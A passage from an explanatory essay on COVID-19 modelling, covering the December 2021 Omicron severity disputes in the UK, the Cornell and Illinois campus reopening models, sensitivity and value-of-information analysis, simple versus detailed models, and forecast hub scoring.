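Graham Medley, who chaired SPI-M-O, told the Science and Technology Committee that Omicron also had a shorter generation time than Delta and that people had changed their behaviour dramatically around 15 December. Barnard and colleagues inferred an R of 4.0 from the growth rate, assuming 5.5 days between one infection and the next. If the interval was half as long, the same growth rate implies an R of only about 2. Stopping the wave would then take a 50% cut in transmission instead of 75%, and the same amount of voluntary caution would provide much more of the cut needed. Neither LSHTM nor Warwick had tried to predict voluntary caution.

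The advisers' statements about severity seem to conflict because they compared it with different things. December 2021 advice released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) expressed high confidence that transmissibility and immune escape would affect admissions much more than severity would. Dyson and Keeling (2021), in *Warwick Omicron Modelling*, reported on 22 December that severity had the greatest impact, but they were comparing it with the timing and strength of restrictions, having already fitted transmissibility to the observed growth. A small error in transmissibility matters more than the same error in severity because its effect compounds. But by then modellers had data on growth, while their values for severity still differed tenfold.

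### The dispute over the milder scenarios

On 18 December Fraser Nelson, the editor of The Spectator, questioned Medley on Twitter. Nelson complained in *My Twitter conversation with the chairman of the Sage Covid modelling committee* that LSHTM had assumed Delta's severity throughout, despite signs from South Africa that Omicron was milder. The bank JP Morgan had adjusted LSHTM's model and found that COVID-19 patients would fill only 33% of the number of beds they had filled at the January 2021 peak, a load hospitals could manage without new restrictions. Nelson asked why ministers had not seen such a scenario. Medley replied, "We generally model what we are asked to model," and added that decision-makers were generally interested only in situations that required a decision. Robert Dingwall, a former government vaccine adviser, thought the exchange revealed a fundamental problem of scientific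 ethics.

The bank's calculation changed two assumptions, although Nelson presented the result as the effect of changing one. Halving the hospitalisation rate reduced bed occupancy to 57% of the earlier peak. Reducing it to about a third also required shortening the average hospital stay from eight days to three.

Medley and five other modellers replied in The Spectator's *SPI-M modellers* (2021) that some groups had included a milder Omicron, and that nobody could yet tell which scenarios were more likely. The documents support them. Warwick's slides of 13 December include runs with severity as low as 10% of Delta's, and SPI-M-O explained on 19 December that its summary table for SAGE had used Warwick's 20% to 50% runs. Nelson was right about LSHTM's paper but wrong about the committee's evidence as a whole. The Institute for Government's *New approach needed to avoid Covid data disputes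 and modelling misunderstanding* also rejects the claim that the modellers had published only a worst case, but adds that Medley's tweets could easily have caused confusion.

But the milder runs were easy to miss, because the table of 15 December merges both groups' results into one range without showing which severity produced the 600 or the 6,000. LSHTM had at least stated its assumption. Clark's *The case for lockdown is weakening as real-world data comes in* quotes its warning that lower severity would reduce the projected number of severe outcomes. On 22 December, in *Omicron scenarios* (Barnard, Davies and colleagues, 2021), the group added runs at 70% of Delta's severity and acknowledged "substantial confusion" over what equal severity meant.

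Nelson's stronger complaint was that nobody had said how likely each scenario was. Medley told the Science and Technology Committee that experts could perhaps have estimated probabilities for the biological inputs, but that there was no time. He said policy and behaviour were too unpredictable. His worst outcome, he said, would be a government asking why nobody had told it things could get so bad. He also admitted that the lower end of a range should be more optimistic than what actually happens, and that this time it had not been.

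Giving the low-severity runs more prominence might not have reassured ministers much. SPI-M-O reported that, even at 20% of Delta's severity, Warwick's model gave a peak of 3,000 to 9,000 hospital admissions a day without further measures. In the end, the government sped up boosters, put hospitals on standby and kept to Plan B.

### How hospital records settled it

Modellers needed to know whether someone infected with Omicron was less likely to go to hospital than a similar person infected with Delta. They could not have learned this from antibody surveys, because most people already had antibodies when Omicron emerged. They also could not infer it for Britain from South Africa's early figures, because South Africa's population was younger and had a different history of infection and vaccination.

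A PCR test common in British laboratories failed to detect one of the virus's genes in Omicron samples but usually found it in Delta samples, so researchers could tell the variants apart without sequencing and link each result to hospital records. Imperial College London's *Some reduction in hospitalisation for Omicron v Delta in England* analyses 56,000 Omicron and 269,000 Delta cases from the first two weeks of December. In an update on 5 January, Imperial College COVID-19 Response Team's *Omicron* (2022) explains how the team adjusted for age, region and date, so that a younger group of patients would not make the virus look milder than it was.

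On 15 December SPI-M-O expected this evidence to take four to six weeks, but the first estimates arrived within a week. According to SPI-M-O's *Consensus statement on COVID-19, 22 December 2021*, the estimated risk of hospital admission, based on data from South Africa, Scotland and England, was 15% to 80% lower than with Delta. The group had little confidence in any particular figure, and pointed out that a 20% reduction would mean four times as many admissions as an 80% reduction. But four weeks after South Africa's first report, it now considered the scenario with Delta's full severity "highly unlikely".

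Two weeks later, Keeling and Dyson (2022), in *Warwick Omicron Modelling*, varied severity and generation time together and marked the combinations that contradicted recent hospital admissions, much as history matching does. Half of Delta's severity with Delta's generation time gave a peak of over 10,000 admissions a day, which the data ruled out. With 20% of Delta's severity and half its generation time, the peak was around 2,000. Lowering either input lowers the peak, so admissions data alone could not determine how much each contributed to that difference. Separating their effects required the linked records to estimate severity and studies of who infected whom to estimate generation time.

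## University reopening models at Cornell and Illinois

In the summer of 2020, American universities had to decide whether to bring students back while most inputs to any COVID-19 model were still uncertain. Cornell University and the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign both built models and reopened with frequent testing of people without symptoms. Cornell's published projection for the autumn was about five times too high, but the decision it supported held up well. Illinois expected about 700 cases in the whole semester and passed that number little more than a week into term.

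### Why Cornell expected more infections online

On 30 June 2020, Cornell's president, Martha Pollack, announced that the campus would open, citing a projection by the university's own modellers that online classes would lead to more infections than in-person classes. According to Inside Higher Ed, they projected 1,254 infections and 16 hospital admissions if classes met in person, and about 7,200 infections and more than 60 admissions if classes were online.

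The result depended on students returning even if classes were online. Many had already signed leases, and the modellers assumed that about 9,000 would live in the surrounding town of Ithaca. Cornell could make students on campus take tests by threatening to lock them out of their halls or email accounts. It expected to have little power over students taking only online classes, and the June model assumed that Cornell would not test them at all.

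*Modeling for COVID-19 college reopening decisions* (Frazier, Cashore and colleagues, 2022) describes the simulation as a compartmental model with separate compartments for groups such as undergraduates in crowded housing. Each day the program tests a random share of each group and isolates those who test positive. Contact tracing moves some of their contacts into quarantine a day later. The number of new infections varies randomly around an average. The central value of R0 is 2.5.

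### Sampling 2,000 parameter settings

Frazier and colleagues gave each parameter a plausible range based on what researchers knew in June 2020. They then ran the model with 2,000 combinations of values, chosen by Latin hypercube sampling. This method divides each input's range into as many equal slices as there are runs, and uses every slice exactly once. With four runs and two inputs, the design might look like this:

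| Run | R0 | Share of infections a test detects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0–2.5 | 60–70% |
| 2 | 2.5–3.0 | 40–50% |
| 3 | 3.0–3.5 | 70–80% |
| 4 | 3.5–4.0 | 50–60% |

The program pairs the slices at random and picks a random value inside each one. A two-by-two grid would also take four runs but would try only two values of each input. The advantage grows with the number of inputs, because the modeller can choose any number of runs for a Latin hypercube but not for a full grid. With very few runs, though, the random pairing could by chance raise both inputs together, making their effects impossible to separate.

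To rank the parameters, the team fitted a linear model to the results:

infections ≈ a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each slope b estimates the number of infections added per one-unit rise in its parameter x. Multiplying the slope by the width of the parameter's range gives the change in infections across that range. If raising R0 by 0.1 added 30 infections and the range were 2.0 wide, the change would be 600 infections.

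Several parameters scored more than 500, although the central projection in the 2022 paper was only about 250 infections. R0, test sensitivity, the chance that an infected person develops symptoms, and two inputs for contact tracing all mattered a great deal. Symptoms matter because people who feel ill may report themselves, whereas only testing or tracing can find the others.

A straight-line fit is easy to explain to a university president, but it leaves out the interactions that Sobol indices can measure. A common alternative is partial rank correlation. The modeller ranks the runs by each input and by the output, so outputs of 10, 20, 40 and 1,000 infections become 1, 2, 3 and 4. For each input, the modeller then predicts its ranks and the output's ranks from those of the other inputs, and correlates the two sets of prediction errors to get a value between −1 and 1.

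Ranking stops a few enormous outbreaks from dominating the analysis, and it works for curved relationships as long as they always rise or always fall. However, readers can't tell from a correlation of 0.8 whether an input adds 50 infections or 5,000. Frazier and colleagues' scores measure the size of that effect, so they are more useful to someone planning quarantine rooms.

### The worst case for the number and for the decision

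The team also estimated how bad the outcome could plausibly be. Because it is almost impossible for every parameter to take its worst value at once, they treated the ranges as 95% intervals of independent normal distributions and defined a "pessimism level". At level 0.99, only 1% of parameter settings should produce more infections than the scenario, which uses the most likely of the equally bad settings.

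Testing everyone on campus twice a week kept infections below 1,000 in all but the most pessimistic scenarios. Among those, infections rose quickly with the level of pessimism, so twice-weekly testing was not safe across the whole plausible range. More frequent testing kept infections low even at a pessimism level of 0.99, and Cornell's leaders decided to test as often as they reliably could.

The university could also close the campus if cases passed a threshold. In simulations with this rule, total infections eventually fell as the pessimism level rose, because faster outbreaks reached the threshold sooner.

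Frazier and colleagues then drew 200 parameter settings at random and simulated an in-person and an online semester with each. This later version of the model offered online students voluntary tests, which fewer of them took. In-person teaching led to fewer infections in almost all 200 settings, and only slightly more in the rest.

Transmission is high in the pessimistic scenario for the number of infections, but in the pessimistic scenario for choosing in-person over online teaching, R0 is below its central value. When the virus spreads slowly, few people catch it under either plan, and the online semester can lead to fewer infections because fewer students are in town. Cornell's choice was therefore most likely to be wrong when it would cause few extra infections.

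Changing R0 could therefore change the projected number of infections several times over without changing which option looked better. The usual rankings of parameters measure only how much each one changes the projected number, not whether it changes the decision. Associated Press (2020) reported the modellers' conclusion that two to ten times more people would be infected with online teaching. That estimate is very imprecise, but in-person teaching results in fewer infections across the whole range.

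The decision was more sensitive to what online students would do. In the June model, the two options broke even if only 2,000 students returned. Some students and instructors objected that the survey behind the figure of 9,000 was weeks old and predated new outbreaks and travel rules. In that survey, 31% of undergraduates said they were very likely to return and 22% somewhat likely. If only the first group had returned, that would still have been roughly 4,600 students, more than twice the break-even number. The assumption that the university could not test returning students was harder to check.

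### What it is worth to learn a parameter

Decision theorists measure this kind of sensitivity by the expected value of information, which is how much better the average outcome would be if the decision-maker could learn a parameter before choosing. If L(a) is the number of infections under option a, the value of learning a parameter θ is

value(θ) = minₐ E[L(a)] − E_θ[minₐ E[L(a) | θ]]

The first term is the expected number of infections under the option that looks best now. The second is the average number if the decision-maker learns θ before choosing the best option for that value. The difference is never negative, because the decision-maker can still choose the original option after learning θ.

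Suppose a university is choosing between in-person and online teaching, and has made-up projections that depend on two unknowns, each with two equally likely values:

| | In person | Online, few students take tests | Online, most students take tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low R0 | 200 | 600 | 150 |
| High R0 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 750 |

In-person teaching leads to 600 infections on average and online teaching to 1,125, so the university should teach in person. If R0 is low, the averages are 200 in person and 375 online. If R0 is high, they are 1,000 and 1,875. In-person teaching leads to fewer infections in both cases, so learning R0 would not improve the decision, even though every projection is five times larger when R0 is high.

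Now suppose the university learns whether online students would take tests before it chooses. If few would, it teaches in person and expects 600 infections. If most would, it moves online and expects 450. The average is 525, which is 75 fewer than with its original plan to teach in person. A sensitivity analysis of the in-person projection would have ranked this input last, because online students' testing has no effect on that projection.

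The value of learning R0 also depends on the university's options. If the university could buy extra tests, learning R0 might become worthwhile, because extra tests prevent more infections when R0 is high.

Sometimes it is better to choose an option that doesn't depend on an unknown quantity. Cornell chose to swab the front of the nose, which is more comfortable than sampling deep in the nasal passage but detects fewer infections. It could measure the front-of-nose swab's sensitivity before term, and found it good enough. But it could find out how many students would skip an unpleasant test only after the programme had started.

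### How Cornell's year turned out

About three-quarters of students returned, and the campus had fewer than 250 infections that autumn. The June projection of 1,254 was too high largely because the team had worked in a hurry and set three important parameters to cautious values. Actual infections stayed close to the central scenario in the 2022 paper, a match that Frazier and colleagues call accidental.

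They also refitted the model to the real semester and simulated an online one. The online semester would have matched the result of reopening only if more than 80% of the returning students had kept taking tests throughout the autumn. This supports the decision to reopen only moderately, because the check relies on the same model and nobody observed an online semester at Cornell.

Ranoa, Holland and colleagues (2022) report in *Mitigation of SARS-CoV-2 transmission at a large public university* that Illinois required every student living in the area to take tests, so a university could require more of off-campus students than Cornell had assumed. But even though Illinois held in-person classes and could keep people out of buildings, only about 60% of students were highly compliant throughout the semester. Most of the others complied to some extent. Cornell would probably have struggled to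 get better compliance from students who took classes only online.

### The Illinois forecast

The Illinois team, led by the physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Sergei Maslov, built an individual-based model of 46,850 people. Simulated students followed timetables based on real classes from autumn 2019 and went to cafés, libraries, restaurants and parties. About 7,000 of them went to bars on Thursdays and weekends.

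The program tracked how much virus each person breathed in, measured in quanta. One quantum is the dose that infects 63% of susceptible people. An infectious student gave off 4 quanta an hour in a quiet classroom and 150 in a loud bar, with adjustments for the stage of infection, masks and ventilation.

Ranoa and colleagues also made a simpler estimate of the effect of testing, by adding up how infectious a person is on each day before a test detects the infection. In this calculation, weekly testing reduces transmission to about 70% of normal and twice-weekly testing to 45%. With an R0 near 3, testing twice a week would still leave R at about 1.35, so the university also needed masks, distancing and contact tracing. In the individual-based model, masks, distancing and testing together reduced R to 0.35, and the full programme reduced it to 0.19.

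One very accurate forecast came from *Entry screening and multi-layer mitigation of COVID-19 cases* (Elbanna, Wong and colleagues, 2020), which multiplied 45,000 returning students by an estimated prevalence of 0.6% to predict that entry tests would find about 270 infections. The university found 288 from 12 to 23 August.

The next forecast was too low. The team expected this initial group to infect few others and, according to IPM Newsroom, predicted about 700 cases for the entire semester. By 3 September nearly 800 students had tested positive, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Hard Lessons of Modeling the Coronavirus Pandemic*. The day before, the chancellor had limited students to essential activities for two weeks, and officials had warned of up to 8,000 cases by Thanksgiving if nothing changed. Elbanna and colleagues' paper, which states that the initial bump "will be contained",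 appeared online the same day.

### The students who did not isolate

Simmons and Robinson, in *University attributes spike in COVID-19 cases to illegal student behavior*, quote Goldenfeld explaining that the model already assumed students would go to bars and parties without masks, but not that students who knew they were infected would still go to parties, host them or avoid calls from health officials. The local health district said that around ten students were not answering its calls.

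A few infected people at crowded parties can start many infections, but the team's later analysis suggests that far more than ten students failed to comply with isolation and quarantine. When Ranoa and colleagues compared the model with the recorded cases, compliance seemed to have been between 50% and 70% for most of the period, depending on how many infections came from outside the campus.

Compliance of 60% doesn't fully explain the outbreak. At that level, the individual-based model still gave an R of 0.5, low enough for cases to fall quickly. The actual R rose above 1 four times that semester and was often 0.75 to 0.85 between those rises. The model may have spread non-compliance too evenly, since the students who ignored the rules probably also had the most contacts. It also assumed that test results would take five hours, but they took 11 on average. Elbanna and colleagues had noted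 that the speed of the decline depended on this delay.

The simpler calculation shows how much could depend on compliance. If masks and distancing had reduced R to 2, twice-weekly testing would lower it to 0.9, provided everyone who tested positive isolated. If only 60% isolated, testing would on average reduce transmission to 67% of its level without testing, and R would be 1.34. Compliance could therefore determine whether the plan worked at all, unlike R0 in the comparison at Cornell.

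Elbanna and colleagues had warned that non-compliance could be "very destructive". According to the provost, Andreas Cangellaris, social scientists had told the university that not everyone would obey, and the modelling took some of this into account. He had expected students to "step up" because they wanted to be on campus.

Goldenfeld told Quanta Magazine that the model was meant to show whether the measures could work, not to predict the number of cases on a given date. That is a reasonable use of a model, but whether the measures could work also depended on compliance.

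If the university had learned the true level of compliance in August, it might still have reopened, but probably with a different plan. In September the university began testing undergraduates three times a week in the worst-affected buildings and used text messages to isolate people faster. The share of people testing positive fell from a peak of 2.86% on 30 August to 0.25% on 12 September. Ranoa and colleagues can't say which measure caused the fall, because the university introduced them together.

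At least 2,900 people tested positive over the semester, about four times the forecast. But classrooms stayed open, and the university recorded no COVID-19 hospital admissions or deaths among its students and staff.

Cornell needed a similar correction a year later, when it had much better data on its own students. For autumn 2021 it planned to test vaccinated students once a week, but the Delta variant spread faster than the plan allowed for. In late August the university increased testing in fraternities and sororities, hired more contact tracers and began isolating infected students one day after taking their samples instead of two. Cases then fell sharply.

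## Whether more detailed models forecast better

Cornell's fairly simple model supported a good decision despite an inaccurate projection, while the more detailed Illinois model did not capture how many infected students would not isolate. Both cases fit a common view that a model's sophistication matters less than a few key inputs. Past forecasts a few weeks ahead support this view fairly well, but it is less convincing for comparisons of policies, because a simple model often can't represent how the policies differ.

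### What detail adds and what it costs

A very simple model may assume that everyone mixes with everyone, which is false. Adding age groups, households or workplaces can remove some of this structural error, but each addition needs numbers that somebody has to measure or guess. If the errors are independent and add together, then

expected squared error = (structural error)² + sum of (parameter errors)²

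Added detail can make a model better or worse, depending on how well the modellers know the new inputs. Suppose a simple model overestimates infections by 20% because of its structure, and its one parameter typically adds an error of 10%. Its typical error is √(400 + 100), or 22%. A detailed model has no structural error but has five more parameters, and each of the six adds 10%, so its typical error is √600, or 24%. If good surveys reduce the error from each new parameter to 5%, the total falls to √(100 + 125), or 15%.

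Jahedi and Yorke (2020), in *When the Best Pandemic Models are the Simplest*, argue that modellers usually know them badly. They imagine a chain in which someone infects a housemate, the housemate rides a crowded bus, and some of the passengers go on to a football game. The number of infections at the game is a product of four uncertain numbers. If modellers know each of them only to within a factor of two, the highest possible product is 16 times the lowest. (The typical error is smaller, because some guesses will be too high and others too low.)

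In practice, modellers adjust such numbers until the simulated epidemic grows as fast as the real one. Jahedi and Yorke question the need for the chain, since modellers could set the growth rate directly. Their argument is good if the aim is to project total infections. But a government deciding whether to restrict buses or football games needs the separate numbers, and calibrating to the growth rate doesn't provide them.

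Calibrating to more data may not help enough. In *Forecasting the spread of SARS-CoV-2 is inherently ambiguous*, Koenen, Balvert and colleagues (2021) simulated the 17 million people of the Netherlands with 432 combinations of assumptions about symptoms, fatality, immunity and transmission. Several combinations gave realistic numbers of deaths and intensive care admissions for the first month, but widely different numbers of infected or immune people.

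### One parameter against ten groups

Jahedi and Yorke compared two models of their own. The simple one, Model E+, advances one generation of infection at a time, which they take to be about a week:

Iₙ₊₁ = Sₙ(1 − exp(−βₙIₙ))

Sₙ₊₁ = Sₙ − Iₙ₊₁

I is the share of the population that is infectious in week n, and S is the share still susceptible. The only parameter is β, the number of potentially infectious contacts per infectious person that week. If 1% of people are infectious, 99% are susceptible and β is 3, then 0.99 × (1 − exp(−0.03)), or 2.9%, of the population will be infectious the following week.

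The more detailed one, Model J, divides the population into ten equal groups that can have different numbers of contacts, and lets infectiousness vary with days since infection. Jahedi and Yorke scaled every version so that infections at first tripled each week, but the versions then produced very different epidemics. In one version 3% of people never caught the virus, compared with 45% in another. Three versions differed more from one another than their average did from Model E+. Jahedi and Yorke concluded that policymakers gain little from the extra complexity.

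Jahedi and Yorke didn't test either model against a real epidemic, so this comparison doesn't show that the simple model is more accurate. Model E+ gives a single answer, that about 6% of people are never infected, because it assumes that everyone has the same number of contacts. Leaving out a parameter amounts to guessing its value, and this guess is probably wrong.

The simple model was more useful for checking other people's forecasts. In April 2020 the New York Times published several groups' projections of deaths in New York City, and one, from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, fell much faster than the others. Jahedi and Yorke worked out what Model E+ would need to reproduce each curve. It could reproduce the institute's curve only if infectious people already outnumbered susceptible ones by 1.6 to 1, or if contacts were about to fall almost to zero. A policymaker could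 reasonably have asked the forecasters which of these they believed.

The two models also agreed about the effect of a six-week intervention. In Model E+, reducing β from 3 to 1.6 left about 25% of people uninfected at the end of the epidemic, while a much stricter intervention left only about 18%. A large second wave followed the stricter intervention, much as one followed school closures in Report 9's model. Model J showed the same pattern, so comparing these policies did not require the extra detail.

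### Uneven contact and herd immunity

An epidemic reaches the herd-immunity threshold when enough people are immune for infections to fall without any measures. If everyone has the same number of contacts, the threshold is 1 − 1/R0, which is 50% for an R0 of 2 and 60% for 2.5. Avery and colleagues point out that with an R0 of 2, another 30% of the population catches the virus after the epidemic passes the threshold.

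Uneven contact lowers the threshold because the people with the most contacts tend to become immune first, and they would also have spread the virus most. The table shows five versions of Model J. The last column gives Jahedi and Yorke's results, and the R0 values and thresholds are rough calculations from their assumptions.

| Relative contacts across the ten groups | Days when infectious | R0 | Herd-immunity threshold | Never infected |
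|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 6–10 | 3.4 | 71% | 3% |
| All equal | 5–9 | 2.9 | 66% | 5.5% |
| Rising evenly from 1 to 10 | 5–9 | 2.9 | 50% | 21% |
| Rising from 1 to 100 (squares) | 5–9 | 2.9 | 37% | 40% |
| Rising from 1 to 100 (squares) | 4–8 | 2.5 | 33% | 45% |

With R0 fixed at 2.9, the threshold falls from 66% to 37% as contacts become more uneven. In a model with equal contacts, R0 would have to fall to 1.6 to lower the threshold as much, well below the range of 2.0 to 2.6 in Report 9. So the model's structure can affect the threshold more than the dispute over R0 does. Early case counts can't distinguish between the rows, because infections triple each week in all of them.

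Uneven susceptibility has a similar but weaker effect because it changes only the chance of catching the virus, while differences in contact also change the chance of passing it on. Suppose half the population is three times as easy to infect as the other half, but everyone is equally infectious once ill. With an R0 of 2.4, the threshold is about 49% instead of 58%.

The lower thresholds are easy to misuse. The 37% figure comes from assuming that the busiest tenth of people have 100 times as many contacts as the quietest tenth throughout the epidemic, which is probably too extreme. If people change jobs or habits, or if restrictions kept the busiest people at home during the first wave, the threshold will be higher. The 37% figure also applies only to immunity gained through infection. A vaccine given to people at random doesn't reach the busiest people first, so the threshold for vaccination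 would still be 66%.

Uneven contact is a reason to add detail to a model, but the model may not need to be very large, because much of the effect comes from one additional quantity, the variation in people's contacts.

### When more inputs mean more uncertainty

In *Models with higher effective dimensions tend to produce more uncertain estimates*, Puy, Beneventano and colleagues (2022) studied the drawbacks of detail in models from several fields. Their first measure of complexity is the number of inputs with a total Sobol index above 0.05, a common cutoff for calling an input influential. Their second is the number of inputs that have to interact to explain 99% of the output's variance. Both measures equal two in the earlier example with contact levels and isolation delays, because both inputs and their interaction matter.

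The researchers generated more than two million artificial models by randomly combining 13 types of mathematical curve. The relative spread of the outputs tended to increase as the models gained inputs and interactions. Adding interactions increased the spread even when the number of inputs was fixed at 15. Adding inputs without the most complex interactions did not necessarily increase it.

They then examined three published COVID-19 models of increasing detail. The simplest included waning immunity, the next added vaccination, and the last added different vaccination strategies. The first two were almost equally uncertain, even though the second was more complex by both measures. The third was more uncertain, especially about infections later in the simulation, and interactions among at least four inputs affected most of its results.

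This is good evidence that detail often widens the range of results, but a wider range doesn't necessarily mean a less accurate forecast. Puy and colleagues deliberately studied models with no data to check them against, so they could not measure accuracy. In another of their examples, two popular formulas for water loss from crops can give answers that differ by a factor of two or more. An irrigation model that uses only one formula gives a much narrower range than a model that allows for either, but only because it ignores the doubt about which formula is right.

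The Conversation's *How a quest for mathematical truth and complex models*, a popular account of the research, goes further and puts the burden of proof on modellers who think detail improves accuracy. That seems too strong, because modellers who leave out a real process should also have to justify their choice.

Puy and colleagues are more convincing about testing. If a model takes days to run, nobody can run it thousands of times to find out how uncertain it is, and people may trust it too much because its faults are hard to expose. Wood and Wit could test Imperial's lockdown model partly because their own version ran much faster. But the number of inputs alone is a poor guide to complexity, since only a few of CovidSim's inputs had much influence on its projected deaths.

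### How forecast hubs score models

Forecast hubs test accuracy by collecting forecasts from many teams every week in a common format, before anyone knows the outcome, and later comparing them with the reported numbers. The CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst started the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub in April 2020. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored 28 of the hub's models on weekly deaths over 79 weeks, up to October 2021.

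Each team submitted a range of possible outcomes as well as a central estimate. The hub's main measure is the weighted interval score, where lower is better. For an interval from l to u and an actual value y, the score is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which y falls outside the interval)

where α is the probability that the forecaster gives to values outside the interval. For a 50% interval of 40 to 60 deaths and an actual number of 30, the score is 20 for the width plus 4 × 10 for the miss, or 60. An interval of 20 to 80 would also score 60, because it contains the right number but is three times as wide. If there had been 50 deaths, the narrow interval would have scored 20 and the wide one 60. The full score is a weighted average over several intervals and the error of the central estimate. It therefore penalises both false confidence and excessive caution.

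The hub also scored a baseline forecast, which kept weekly deaths over the next month at last week's level, with a range based on past changes. A relative score of 0.75 means 25% less error than the baseline, after adjusting for how difficult each model's forecasts were.

### What the forecast records show

In the US hub, 17 of 26 individual models beat the baseline, three of them by only 1% or 2%. The hub's own ensemble, which combined the submitted forecasts, did best, with a relative score of 0.61, and was the only model to beat the baseline in every location. The best individual model scored 0.63.

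The leading models included both mechanistic models, which simulate how infection spreads, and mostly statistical models, which extrapolate patterns in the data. GLEAM, a mechanistic model that includes travel between local populations, scored 0.77, and a time-series model from Carnegie Mellon University scored 0.78. Extra data didn't guarantee success either. Three of the seven best individual models used only reported cases, hospital admissions and deaths.

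These results can't isolate the effect of detail. Cramer and colleagues note that the hub didn't ask teams to submit the same model with and without a particular feature. A crude model may therefore beat a detailed one because a better team built it.

*The influence of model structure and geographic specificity on predictive accuracy* compared 181,851 forecasts from 47 models in the European hub. To make the comparison fairer, it adjusted for country, date, the state of the epidemic and the forecast horizon. Some types of model seemed more accurate before the adjustment, but afterwards there was little systematic difference between agent-based, mechanistic, semi-mechanistic and statistical models. Models built for a single country did slightly better than those covering several, but the evidence for this was weak. With so few independent models, the study could have missed a modest advantage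 for one type.

More recent forecasts have had some of the same problems. Schienle (2026) reports that in Germany's 2024–25 respiratory season, most models beat simple benchmarks at forecasting visits to doctors and hospital admissions, but many predicted too early a peak and too flat a curve. For severe respiratory infections, they predicted that hospital admissions would start falling in late January, but the decline began in mid-February. The combined forecast was among the best but, unlike in earlier projects, did not consistently beat the individual models.

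Forecasting programs written by AI have also entered the hubs. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes a Google system that generates forecasting code and keeps improving the versions that score best. On past data for COVID-19 hospital admissions in 2024–25, its forecasts averaged a score of 26, compared with 29 for the CDC hub's ensemble (lower is better).

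*Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (Bracher and Funk, 2026) reanalysed the comparison and found it unfair, because the Google system had used hospital counts that included later corrections, while the hub's teams had only the early reports. When the most recent count later changed by 1% or less, the two did equally well. When it changed by more than 25%, the Google system had 31% less error. Having the corrected current count seems to explain nearly all of the Google system's advantage.

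A revised version competed in real time in 2025–26, without access to later corrections. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) reports that its combined forecasts matched or beat the CDC hub ensembles for influenza, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus. According to Bracher and Funk, it topped the leader boards for all three. The system succeeded by combining models that used a variety of methods, so its success isn't evidence for any one structure or level of detail.

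### From next month to next year

Forecasts become less accurate further into the future. In the US hub, error was about 76% higher at four weeks than at one week. For the two teams that forecast 20 weeks ahead in every state, error at 20 weeks was 2.9 to 4 times as high as at one week, mostly because they failed to allow for new rises in deaths. Even over a few weeks, models tended to predict too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling.

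The models still became more useful relative to the baseline as they forecast further ahead, up to four weeks. Only 11 had a better average score than the baseline one week ahead, but 19 did four weeks ahead. The baseline repeats last week's number, which is hard to beat for next week but much easier after a month of growth or decline.

Assumptions that hardly affect next week's forecast can be decisive at longer range. *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* compared seven models that covered many countries. For forecasts made in October 2020, the typical error rose from 1.0% at one week to 26.9% at 12 weeks. Forecasts for that winter diverged, probably because the models included different assumptions about seasonal effects. Leaving the seasons out of a model doesn't remove this uncertainty, because it amounts to assuming that they have no effect.

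The hub results are weak evidence about simulators such as CovidSim because few hub entries are large individual-based models. According to *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, some entries were also originally built for what-if projections, not for short-term forecasting. A statistical model can do well over a few weeks by continuing the current trend, but that won't help a government that wants to know what would happen over a year under rules it has never tried.

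The evidence doesn't show that either simple or detailed models are generally more accurate for long-term scenarios. It supports giving wide ranges and testing more than one model structure, because uneven contact, seasons and changes in behaviour can all alter the result.

### Questions that need more detail

Avery and colleagues say that a model's complexity should depend on what the modeller is studying. For instance, a model with a single contact rate can't estimate the effect of closing schools while keeping workplaces open.

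Modelling the effect of shielding older people also requires some detail. Suppose a tenth of a population of one million is old, with an IFR of 5%, and everyone else has an IFR of 0.1%. If two-thirds of each group catch the virus, about 3,900 people die. If shielding reduces the share of old people infected to 28%, total infections fall by only 6%, but deaths fall by almost half, to about 2,000. A model with one average IFR would project a 6% fall in deaths.

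But this doesn't require an individual-based model. Jahedi and Yorke suggest adding a "satellite equation" to Model E+. If a person has γ potentially infectious contacts per week, their chance of escaping infection is exp(−γz), where z is the share of the whole population infected by the end of the epidemic. With γ at 0.5 and z at two-thirds, the chance of infection is 28%, the figure used above. The equation assumes that shielding doesn't change the wider epidemic, which is reasonable only if the shielded group is small or causes little of the transmission.

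Contact tracing is harder to add in this way, and Jahedi and Yorke concede that simple models are not good for assessing it and do not replace agent-based ones. In Model E+, people meet at random, so there are no households to trace. Suppose the first person infected in a household infects an average of 0.5 people at home and 0.7 elsewhere, and each person infected at home infects another 0.7 elsewhere. Each infected household infects an average of 1.05 other households (1.5 × 0.7), and the epidemic grows. If tracers quarantine everyone infected at home before those people can infect outsiders, the average falls to 0.70. If tracers reach only half of them in time, it falls to about 0.88.

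This comparison requires a model that includes households, but the result also depends on how quickly tracers work and whether people obey quarantine. If both policies depend on the same uncertain input, an error in it may affect them similarly and leave their ranking unchanged, as was mostly true of R0 in Cornell's choice between in-person and online teaching. An error in an input that affects only one policy is more dangerous because it can reverse the ranking, as it could have for distancing and school closure in Report 9.

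## Whether public discussion should centre on the reproduction number and severity

A wrong input that affects only one policy can change which policy looks better, and hardly anyone outside the modelling team could find the error among CovidSim's 940 parameters. One response is to centre public discussion on how easily an infection spreads and how severe it is, usually expressed as R and the IFR. These numbers work well for judging how dangerous an epidemic is but less well for choosing between measures, because they don't show what a measure would achieve or cost.

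### What outsiders can do with a few numbers

The British government's modelling advisers agreed on a short list of key quantities on 2 March 2020, two weeks before Report 9. POST's *SPI-M-O* (2020), a summary by Parliament's science office, gives an R0 of 2 to 3 for Wuhan, an IFR of 0.5% to 1%, and an estimate that 80% of the UK population would catch the virus. In a population of 67 million, the last two figures imply roughly 270,000 to 535,000 deaths. Report 9's projection of 510,000 for Great Britain, which came from a large simulator, is within that range.

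Outsiders can also check such numbers against one another without access to the code. According to the same list, 8% of infected people would go to hospital and 12% of those would die, which gives an IFR of about 1%, as it should. But the list also puts the death rate among people with symptoms at 0.25% to 4%. The lower end can't be right if the IFR is at least 0.5%, because dividing the same deaths by a smaller group must give a higher rate.

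The public can also follow new data without understanding the models. Antibody surveys, for example, settled the argument over the Oxford model's headline within months.

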